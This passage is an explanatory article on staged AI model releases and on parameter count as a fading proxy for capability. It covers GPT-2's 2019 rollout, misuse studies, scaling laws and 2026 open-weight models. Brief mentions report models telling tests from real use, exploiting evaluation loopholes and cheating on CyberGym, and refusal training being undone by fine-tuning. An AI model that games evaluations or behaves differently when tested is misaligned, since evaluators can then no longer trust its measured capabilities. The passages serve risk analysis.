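# Parameter count as a declining proxy for capability in staged releases

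## Parameters, open weights and release in stages

A staged release makes an AI model, or a series of related models, available in steps, with time between them to study the risks. Each step, or release stage, specifies what the developer releases, to whom, and on what condition. Assigning models to stages requires some measure of how dangerous each one is. In 2019 OpenAI used parameter count, the number of adjustable numbers inside a model, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes from smallest to largest. Since then small models have repeatedly caught up with much larger ones, and parameter count has become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

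### What a model is made of

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The calculation combines the input with a fixed set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes layers of connected nodes, with a weight for the strength of each connection. If each of 1,000 nodes in one layer connects to each of 1,000 nodes in the next, those connections have a million weights. The total number of weights in a model is its parameter count, N, which is what people usually mean by a model's size. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai announced in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*.

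An algorithm sets these numbers during training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a long stretch of text, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all the tokens. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if the probability was one in ten.

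Loss precisely measures how well a model predicts text, but few people want that for its own sake. To find out whether a model can write programs or break into software, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. CyberGym, for example, tests whether a model can find known security flaws in software. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on 1,507 CyberGym tasks and reported the percentage solved.

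Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token, there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here D is the number of training tokens. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) traces this kind of estimate to a 2020 study at OpenAI by Kaplan and colleagues. The 6 comes from counting. To process one token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights, the "backward pass", costs about twice that, another 4N, by the usual assumption that *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) also makes. That gives 6N per token. (For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N becomes the number in use, as *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) explains.)

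The largest GPT-2 makes a good small example. It has about 1.5 billion parameters, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023) puts its training data at 28 billion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (28 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A model half the size, trained on twice as many tokens, would use the same total compute. Two models can therefore match in compute but differ in size, or match in size but differ in compute, so a rule about one does not determine the other. Some laws already use compute. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) notes. That is about 40,000 times the GPT-2 figure.

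### Why publishing weights is final

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people send requests through a website, or let other software send them through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then watch for abuse, refuse some requests, ban users or shut the model off. With open weights, the developer instead posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The training data and code usually stay private, so "open-weight" is more accurate than "open source" for most such models.

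Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI, that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which the *International AI Safety Report* considers a real barrier to casual misusers. Removal does little to stop a determined misuser, who needs only one copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot force anyone to install a fix.

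Publishing weights also makes safeguards easier to remove. When a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, that training is stored in the weights, and Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. One skilled team can do this once and post the result for everyone else. Publishing weights therefore allows other people to make and distribute versions that the developer never tested. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

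People who download a model cannot always run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run Kimi K3, its open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Size therefore still limits who can run a model. That limit can loosen when chips get cheaper or someone makes a smaller version, neither of which the developer controls.

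### What the steps are for

Tse and colleagues recommend staged release for models of intermediate risk, where precautions can make a doubtful risk tolerable. If the risk from a model and its likely modifications is broadly acceptable, they recommend publishing the weights outright. They recommend withholding a model if it exceeds a threshold they regard as unacceptable.

Releasing a model in stages can buy time. In spring 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build complete cyberattacks on its own, to a limited group of trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, reports that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is encouraging, though the figure doesn't show how many were repaired. About five months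 after announcing the model, the company judged that similarly capable models had arrived elsewhere, citing GLM-5.3 as its example.

Commey's paper makes that distinction exact. A private head start is worth something only if defenders finish putting their protection in place before two other events: the public release, and the day on which capable attackers get an equivalent model by some other route. Suppose that defenders finish at an average rate μ, that attackers find a substitute at an average rate λ, and that both waits are random with a constant chance per day. The probability that the defenders win the race in a window of length τ is then

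P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey uses a baseline of λ = 0.95 a year, which means an expected wait of slightly over a year. If defenders need a month on average (μ = 12 a year), a two-week window succeeds about 36% of the time and a five-month window about 92%. Commey offers the baseline as an illustration, not an estimate, and the one-month average is also an assumption. Still, the calculation shows why a short delay may achieve little even when attackers are slow, because the defenders have not finished. A developer also cannot lengthen the window at will. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that Commey cites, leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

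An early stage can also produce evidence. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes the time between stages as time to watch what malicious users do and to research possible harms, and warns that serious research of this kind takes at least weeks and sometimes years. The quality of the evidence depends on who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends audits during a staged release and suggests that a neutral third party choose the early users, since a developer can favor friendly auditors. Auditors who fear losing access may also withhold unflattering results.

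Staged release also gives the developer the option to stop, which is valuable only if the developer would use it and still controls the next step. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by hosting it, and planned to release the weights later. Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, after which Stability AI could no longer withhold them.

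### Two ways to order the steps

GPT-2 came out in stages by model size, with a small model followed by three larger ones, all with public weights. A developer can instead stage access to a single model, typically starting with selected partners, then offering a hosted service, and then publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14, 2026, and at first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled settings, saying that the model had become too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to publish immediately. Broader access and an API came next, according to Tse and colleagues, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on August 28. A Concordia AI researcher told Reuters that they knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s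 Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

A developer can learn different things from staging a release by access than from staging it by model. When access is staged, partners study the same model the public will get. Their findings may still understate the danger, because a hosted model has its safeguards in place and a downloaded one may not. When models are staged, people study a small model to predict how a larger one will behave. This works if the two differ in little besides size, as models in one family usually do because the same developer trains them on the same data with the same methods. Predictions from one family to another are much less reliable.

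A developer can withdraw hosted access, so it can reverse an access-ordered release at any point before the last step. In a model-ordered release with open weights, the developer cannot take back any model it has released, and stopping withholds only the larger models still to come.

A developer who stages releases by model needs a measure of risk to order the models, while one who stages by access needs it to decide whether a model needs stages at all and how much risk is too much for the final stage. Z.ai made these decisions for a single model when it chose its two-week period.

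### What a good measure has to do

The risk is hard to observe in advance because it depends not only on the model but also on who gets it, what else they already have and how well society can defend itself. Developers and regulators therefore rely on a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the risk. A proxy for staged release needs three properties.

A measure used to stage releases should be higher for models that pose more of the risk in question, and the order of models can change from one risk to another. According to the model card, GLM-5.3 scores 84.5 on CyberGym, just ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scores 54.4, Fable 5 78.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5. A developer would therefore rank GLM-5.3 level with the American models or slightly above them for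 the risk of finding flaws, but well below them for the risk of creating attacks.

**A developer can know the parameter count before release.** Nobody can recall released weights, so a measurement made after release is useful only for the next model, and the earlier a measurement is available, the better. A developer chooses the parameter count before training begins and can plan the compute, but can't get a benchmark score until there is a model to test. Learning about a capability late can complicate a release. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities developed faster than it had expected during the last phase of training, and it then held the weights back while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

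**Parameter count is harder to game than a test score.** Developers have commercial reasons to want results on the convenient side of a threshold. They can train a model on a benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident, and the score then exaggerates its ability. When testing for dangerous abilities, they may instead be tempted to use a test too weak to find any. The *International AI Safety Report* finds it increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Even on an ordinary benchmark, CyberGym, Z.ai had to remove the software's version history from the test environment and block all but a few essential websites to prevent the model from cheating.

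Parameter count does well on the second property and fairly well on the third. The developer knows it exactly, and anyone can check it once the weights are out, though a developer can stay under a size limit by training a smaller model for longer. It does poorly on the first. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so the two are the same size. Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows the initial pass through a huge body of text. The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and on ExploitGym, another test of attack-building, the number of tasks solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105. A release policy based on size would have put the two models in the same stage.

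One pair of models is weak evidence of a trend, but the *International AI Safety Report* describes the same shift across the field. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. If size no longer ranks models by capability, release stages need to be defined by something else. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would base decisions about openness on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk", a reasonable aim that developers cannot yet measure. The main measurable alternatives are training compute, general capability scores that merge many benchmarks into one number, and direct tests for dangerous abilities.

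## GPT-2: four releases ordered by parameter count

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had a single training task, predicting the next word, and learned it from WebText, a collection of about 8 million documents. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, explain that they built WebText from web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users. They trained four models on it, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. (OpenAI at first counted the three smaller ones as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of figures appear in writing from 2019.)

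The largest model could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, but on familiar topics such as Brexit it produced reasonable text only about half the time. It sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water.

### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI published only the 124M model. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many organizations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It had not yet committed to a series of releases. MIT Technology Review dates the "staged release" policy to May, when OpenAI revised its decision to withhold the full model.

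OpenAI released the 355M model in May. It judged that the model carried more risk of misuse than the 124M model but substantially less than the 1.5B model, and that many groups could already train something equally capable. It also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, and the demand for beneficial uses. At the same time, it gave the two larger models to selected partners in AI and security research. It also published about 250,000 samples for each model and sampling setting, so outsiders could study the output of models they could not yet download.

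The case for releasing the 774M model in August was more mixed. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which made waiting less useful. But readers found GPT-2's news articles almost as credible as real ones, and detectors of machine-written text were too error-prone to rely on. OpenAI wrote that the findings about readers made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. It released the 774M model anyway and planned to release the largest model in a few months, unless its partners' findings or malicious use of the 774M model changed its mind.

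When OpenAI released the 1.5B model in November, it said that people found the model's text only slightly more credible than the 774M model's, that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that the weights would help with building detectors. Although other developers had released larger language models since August, OpenAI kept to its plan, partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

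### The premises behind the order

The schedule rested on four premises, which OpenAI left mostly implicit:

1. A more capable model has more potential for misuse.
2. A model with more parameters is more capable.
3. Findings on a smaller model help the developer decide whether to release a larger one.
4. Nobody else publishes a comparable model before the schedule ends.

The premises about misuse and capability together imply that the smallest model is the safest to release first. Only the premise about learning justifies the months between releases. If another group publishes a comparable model early, the developer is withholding something people can get elsewhere.

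### Larger models did better, by shrinking amounts

Radford and colleagues tested all four models without training them for any particular task. Their tests included LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context, and WikiText-103, which measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles. The WikiText-103 score is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The table also includes the credibility scores that OpenAI's partners at Cornell University collected.

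| Model | Released | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText-103 perplexity | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | February | 45.99% | 37.50 | – |
| 355M | May | 55.48% | 26.37 | 6.07 |
| 774M | August | 60.12% | 22.05 | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | November | 63.24% | 17.48 | 6.91 |

The four models rank in order of size on nine of the paper's ten language-modeling scores. The exception is a test of guessing missing nouns in children's books, where the 774M model scored slightly higher than the 1.5B model (93.45% versus 93.30%).

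The gains on LAMBADA shrank from 9.5 points to 4.6 and then 3.1. This is partly because the steps in size also shrank, from a factor of 2.9 to 2.2 and then 2.0, but the gain per doubling of size still fell, from about 6.3 points to 4.1 and then 3.1. Prediction of ordinary text, which the models were trained to do, did not level off in the same way. On WikiText-103, the loss fell by about 0.23 per doubling in the first step, 0.16 in the second and 0.23 in the last.

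Readers' reactions matter more than perplexity for judging misuse. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell first compared GPT-2's articles with real ones from the *New York Times*. To imitate a disinformation operation, a person generated samples and periodically picked some to show to readers. In one group, 72% of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for the real ones. They then surveyed people about text from three sizes of the model and calculated a credibility score out of ten for each. The score rose by 0.65 from the 355M-parameter model to the 774M model, but by only 0.19 from the 774M model to the 1.5B model.

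OpenAI treated the small final gain as a reason to release the largest model. That reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because an average credibility score may not reflect how much work a misuser must do to get a usable text. If one model needs three tries and another needs six, a person who picks the best result may get equally convincing articles from both, but the better model halves the work. Such savings in work were one of OpenAI's main worries, because automation makes it easy to produce abuse in bulk.

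### How people sampled the text mattered as much as size

Text from the larger models was also harder to detect. OpenAI trained a simple detector to tell GPT-2's output from human-written web text by how often words and pairs of words appeared. It was right 88% of the time for the 124M model and 74% for the 1.5B model.

Those figures apply when each token is chosen at random according to the model's full set of probabilities, which occasionally produces an unlikely token. Top-K sampling limits the choice to the K most probable tokens. This made the text much easier to detect, and the same detector scored 97% for the 124M model and 93% for the 1.5B model.

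With ordinary sampling, the detector's accuracy was 14 points lower on the largest model than on the smallest, but with Top-K it was only 4 points lower. Switching from ordinary sampling to Top-K raised accuracy by 9 points for the smallest model and 19 for the largest. The 1.5B model with Top-K was easier to detect than the 124M model without it. The sampling method is independent of parameter count, and anyone running the weights can change it.

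Text that software can easily detect can still do harm. Top-K sampling leaves statistical traces that a detector can find, but they don't protect a reader who has no detector. OpenAI used Top-K for the showcase samples in its February announcement, and people found them impressive.

OpenAI later built a stronger detector by fine-tuning a language model. It caught about 95% of the 1.5B model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for use on its own. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a deployed system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Even at 99.9%, a website that checked a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about a thousand of them.

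### The smallest model could already write convincing fake reviews

A misuse may require only a certain level of ability. Once a released model reaches that level, a larger, more capable model adds little danger, and withholding it does not prevent the misuse. Writing fake product reviews with GPT-2 seems to have been such a case.

*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (Adelani, Mai and colleagues, 2019) examines what an attacker with little expertise could do with free models. The team fine-tuned the 124M GPT-2 on 3.6 million Amazon reviews, which took two weeks, and separately on 560,000 Yelp reviews, which took five days. They then gave the model a real review and had it generate 20 fake ones. Only about two thirds of these kept the original's positive or negative opinion, so the team used a second free model, BERT, to filter out the rest.

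They then showed 80 volunteers one real review and three fakes, and asked which was most likely to be real. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With fakes from the fine-tuned model, the volunteers were right 25.9% of the time for Amazon and 28.3% for Yelp, so close to chance that a model twelve times as large could hardly have fooled them more often.

The test was easy for the attacker because the reviews were only three sentences long and most volunteers judged just ten of them. It provides little evidence about whether the 124M model could sustain a long news article. But real reviews are often short, so a seller who wants to flood a shopping site with praise does not need a model that can write a coherent page.

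Fine-tuning had an uneven effect in this study. On Yelp, it raised the fluency rating volunteers gave the text from 2.70 to 3.30 out of 5, close to the 3.49 they gave genuine reviews. On Amazon, the rating rose only from 3.06 to 3.23, and both scores were above the 2.95 for genuine reviews. The volunteers also did poorly at picking out the real review when the fakes came from the model without fine-tuning. But that model's text sometimes did not read like a review at all, and fine-tuning fixed this.

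The fine-tuned model's reviews were also hard for software to detect. Adelani and colleagues tested three detectors, including one from OpenAI, and measured the equal error rate, at which a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine text. The rate was 23.5% for OpenAI's detector and 22.5% for the best combination of detectors. OpenAI reported a detection rate of about 95% for the 1.5B model, so its detectors seem to have done better on ordinary output from the largest model than on fine-tuned output from the smallest. The comparison is rough because the texts and measures differed, but it agrees with OpenAI's observation in August that fine-tuning reduces detection accuracy.

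Researchers on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, another of OpenAI's partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and used them to generate propaganda for each. OpenAI knew about fine-tuning from the start, and had mentioned generating Amazon reviews to order in its February announcement. It nevertheless decided the order of release by comparing the models as it had trained them, although a misuser could fine-tune any published size to improve it for one purpose.

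By November 2019, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay in which Jack Clark, who worked on the release, looked back on the decision. Clark thought that well-founded predictions of AI risks eventually come true, but that people have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. On that view, OpenAI could have been right about the kinds of misuse to expect but wrong about how much the 1.5B model would contribute to them in 2019.

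### The strongest evidence about the largest model came from testing it directly

Some of what OpenAI learned about one size carried over to larger ones. For example, its simple detector did worse on text from the largest model than on text from the smallest, so OpenAI could reasonably expect text from still larger models to be harder to detect.

OpenAI did not have to extrapolate much for its November decision. The Cornell survey included text from the 1.5B model, and OpenAI measured its detector on that model's output. Both were possible because OpenAI already had the model and could share it privately. It could still have obtained the credibility scores and the detection rate if it had published nothing after February and had given its partners the same access.

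Public release of the smaller models provided a different kind of evidence by showing how people used them. The apparent absence of misuse over nine months is somewhat reassuring, but it is weaker evidence about the 1.5B model than about the smaller ones, since a spammer might ignore a model that produces too much nonsense and adopt a better one. Public release also let researchers who were not OpenAI's partners run experiments. Adelani and colleagues could run theirs because anyone could download the 124M model. They found that this model already worked for fake reviews, but by then OpenAI could not take it back.

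The policy would also have been easier to assess if OpenAI had decided in advance what would make it stop. In August it wrote that partners' findings or malicious use might change its plans, but it set no numerical threshold for either. OpenAI treated a gain of 0.19 in credibility as small enough to proceed. It is unclear whether a gain of 0.65 would have been too large, since OpenAI had already released the 774M model, which scored 0.65 higher than the 355M model.

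### Two students published a 1.5B model first

Other organizations cooperated more than OpenAI might have feared. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model for generating and detecting fake news, and at first withheld its larger versions. When OpenAI published the 774M model in August, nobody had publicly released a model the same size as the largest GPT-2.

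*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, released the weights of another 1.5B model that same month. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling had replicated GPT-2 using cloud computing worth about $50,000. They rebuilt the training data from Reddit links and adapted the code for Grover, reusing most of its settings. Their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried.

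The replicators argued that delaying GPT-2 could work only if the model was hard to replicate, and that their own success showed it was not. They also thought publication would help defenders, because the best tools for spotting machine-written text were themselves large language models. That argument depends on whether defenders or misusers make better use of the same weights, which the replication could not settle. The first argument is harder to answer, because for the last three months of OpenAI's schedule, anyone who wanted a 1.5B model could download one, and OpenAI was withholding only its own version.

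The delay before August was more effective, since it kept a 1.5B model from becoming public for about six months. OpenAI had never expected to prevent replication altogether. But it had to revise its estimate of each model's risk as other groups caught up, even though the model's parameter count stayed the same. The company had recognized this in May, when it counted other groups' ability to train a similar model as a reason to release the 355M version.

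### Size ranked one family, not every model

Despite these problems, parameter count was a fair way to order the four GPT-2 models. All four trained on WebText and had the same basic architecture, which Radford and colleagues enlarged by making each layer wider and adding layers, from 12 in the smallest model to 48 in the largest. They tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, separately for each model so that a setting suited to one size would not hurt another's performance. The differences in performance therefore came mainly from size.

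Ordering the four models by training compute would have given the same sequence. If they were all trained on the same number of tokens, the estimate C ≈ 6ND makes compute proportional to parameter count. Because the two rose together, the GPT-2 results can't show whether parameter count is a better measure of capability than compute.

The evidence supports a limited claim. Let f(N, R) be the capability of a model with N parameters and training recipe R, where the recipe covers every choice apart from size, such as data, architecture and length of training. For OpenAI's recipe, f(N, R) rose with N. To rank models from different developers by size, one needs to assume much more:

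if N₁ > N₂, then f(N₁, R₁) > f(N₂, R₂), even when R₁ and R₂ differ.

This is true only when differences in training recipe matter less than differences in size. That assumption failed badly in one of the first attempts to copy GPT-2.

In spring 2019 Connor Leahy, a computer science student in Munich, trained a 1.5B-parameter model using computing power that Google provided for free. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes about 200 hours of work and a week of training on hardware more powerful than OpenAI's. Leahy followed the published description of GPT-2 as closely as possible, but OpenAI had not released its training code or data, so Leahy collected new web pages and guessed at several settings. Leahy also used a different algorithm to adjust the weights because OpenAI's needed more memory than was available.

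At first Leahy planned to publish the model and believed it was a close match for GPT-2. OpenAI then helped to measure it properly. These are the perplexities that Leahy reported in *Addendum*, next to the original paper's figures for OpenAI's smallest and largest models:

| Model | Parameters | WikiText-2 | LAMBADA | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's smallest | 124M | 29.41 | 35.13 | 65.85 |
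| OpenAI's largest | 1.5B | 18.34 | 8.63 | 35.76 |
| Leahy's | 1.5B | 43.79 | 109.47 | 202.29 |

Leahy's model did worse on all three tests than OpenAI's 124M model, which had a twelfth as many parameters and which anyone could already download. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as that one. By size, Leahy's model would have belonged in the final stage with OpenAI's largest.

Leahy thought the flaws were easy to fix, and a few months later the Brown students got close to GPT-2's performance at the same size. Their success depended partly on their training recipe, much of which came from Grover. A developer can also leave a good model undertrained. Radford and colleagues noted that all four of their models were still improving when training stopped, so OpenAI had not reached the limit of what a model of a given size could do. Later developers got much better performance from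 small models.

In 2019, some developers were already using parameter count as a common standard for deciding what to release. In its August timeline, OpenAI notes that the startup AI21 Labs released only a 345M version of its text generator, HAIM, on the grounds that this matched the size of the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. That was a reasonable convention while developers were training similar models in similar ways. But AI21 could learn little from parameter count about whether its 345M model was as capable as OpenAI's, and nothing about how far someone could improve it after release.

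## How smaller models came to match larger ones

Thinking Machines Lab released two open-weight models in July 2026, Inkling on July 15 with 975 billion parameters and Inkling-Small on July 30 with 276 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Inkling uses 41 billion parameters per token and Inkling-Small uses 12 billion, so Inkling-Small is less than a third of Inkling's size by either count.

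Their overall performance is nearly the same. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) puts Inkling at 41 and Inkling-Small at 40 on the testing company's Intelligence Index, which merges nine tests. The individual results in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) differ more:

| Test | Task | Inkling-Small (276B) | Inkling (975B) |
|---|---|---|---|
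| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | Expert questions in many subjects | 31.6% | 29.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work, rated by comparison | 1269 | 1238 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| τ³-Banking | Handling bank customers' requests | 15.5% | 23.7% |
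| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 20.6% | 43.9% |

Inkling-Small's leads are narrow. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a 2.3-point lead is four or five questions. The GDPval-AA figures are Elo ratings, and on the usual scale a 31-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. The lead on Humanity's Last Exam is more convincing, because Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that it held at every setting for reasoning length. Artificial Analysis also found Inkling-Small ahead on both GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

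Inkling-Small trails Inkling by only 1.6 points on AIME 2026, but by much more on τ³-Banking and SimpleQA. It answered fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly, and on Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge it scored 31% to Inkling's 40%. The τ³-Banking result is less certain, since Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small* later listed 18.8% for the smaller model. Inkling-Small therefore matches Inkling in reasoning and programming but recalls fewer facts, which take parameters to store.

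OpenAI released GPT-2 from smallest to largest, with all four models trained in much the same way. Thinking Machines Lab began training Inkling-Small after Inkling and used the extra time to improve its methods. It changed the mix of training data and other parts of the recipe, trained Inkling-Small partly with Inkling as a teacher, and then added two weeks of training on programming tasks. Because all of this changed at once, the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. It also can't show how well Inkling would have done with the same improvements, and Inkling might well have stayed ahead. But a developer has to decide how to release the models it has, and a release policy based on size would treat Inkling-Small as safer even though it programs at least as well.

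### More text for each parameter

For several years developers improved models largely by making them bigger. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and GPT-4 had an estimated 1.8 trillion (Erdil, 2024, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*). A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues encouraged this growth because it implied that developers with more compute should use most of it to add parameters and relatively little to train on more text.

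In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind came to a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameter count N and its number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

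DeepMind already had a large model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters and nearly five times as much text. The formula gives these losses:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280B | 300B | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
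| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4T | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

The estimate C ≈ 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so the two took about the same compute to train. Gopher was trained on only about one token per parameter, and most of its avoidable loss came from the shortage of text. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Compared with Gopher, its smaller size raised its loss by 0.031, but its additional text lowered it by 0.088. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

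The original constants were somewhat off. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a figure in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's loss is still lower, but by about half as much as before.

The corrected constants also explain DeepMind's choice of 20 tokens per parameter better than the original ones do. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute and makes the model 1% smaller, which frees enough compute for about 1% more text. The loss from limited size rises by about α percent of itself, and the loss from limited text falls by about β percent of itself. The developer should keep shrinking the model until the two changes cancel:

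α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Chinchilla, the corrected constants give 0.028 on both sides, so the model was almost exactly the best size for its compute budget. The original constants give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right, which would mean that DeepMind should have made it even smaller. For Gopher, the corrected constants give 0.017 and 0.048, which are far from equal.

### Training longer to save on use

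Chinchilla's balance minimizes the cost of training but leaves out the cost of running the model afterward. Running a dense model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a smaller model saves money on every token it generates. Erdil argues that the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 made this saving much more important. Developers began to "overtrain", using a smaller model and more text than Chinchilla's balance calls for.

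Under the corrected formula, training a smaller model on more data can save compute overall. A model of 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, reaches the same loss if it trains on 3.6 trillion tokens. That takes about 30% more training compute, but running the model takes half as much. The savings offset the extra training compute after the model has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users.

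Erdil notes, for example, that Meta used far more compute on Llama 3 70B than on Llama 2 70B, though the two models are the same size. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, or roughly 29 and 214 tokens per parameter. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) puts the Inkling model's training data at 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. That is about 1,100 tokens for each parameter the model uses at a time, which is higher than Llama 3's ratio, but only about 46 for each of its total parameters.

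Erdil estimated that by late 2024 leading models had shrunk to around a tenth of GPT-4's size, with GPT-4o at perhaps 200 billion parameters. OpenAI had not published that number, so Erdil inferred it from the model's price and speed. He warned that it could easily be off by a factor of two. Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, and some open-weight models released since then have well over a trillion parameters.

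Overtraining has limits. By the same formula, a 17.5-billion-parameter model would need 29 trillion tokens and about five times Chinchilla's compute to match Chinchilla's loss. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the loss due to the model's size alone would exceed Chinchilla's total avoidable loss.

Yet in 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, and reported a score of 91.1% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the exam on which Chinchilla scored 67.6%. An exam score differs from loss, and Qwen3.5-9B can reason at length before it answers, but extra text of the same kind probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The formula's constants describe one training recipe, which developers have since changed.

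### Better text and text written by models

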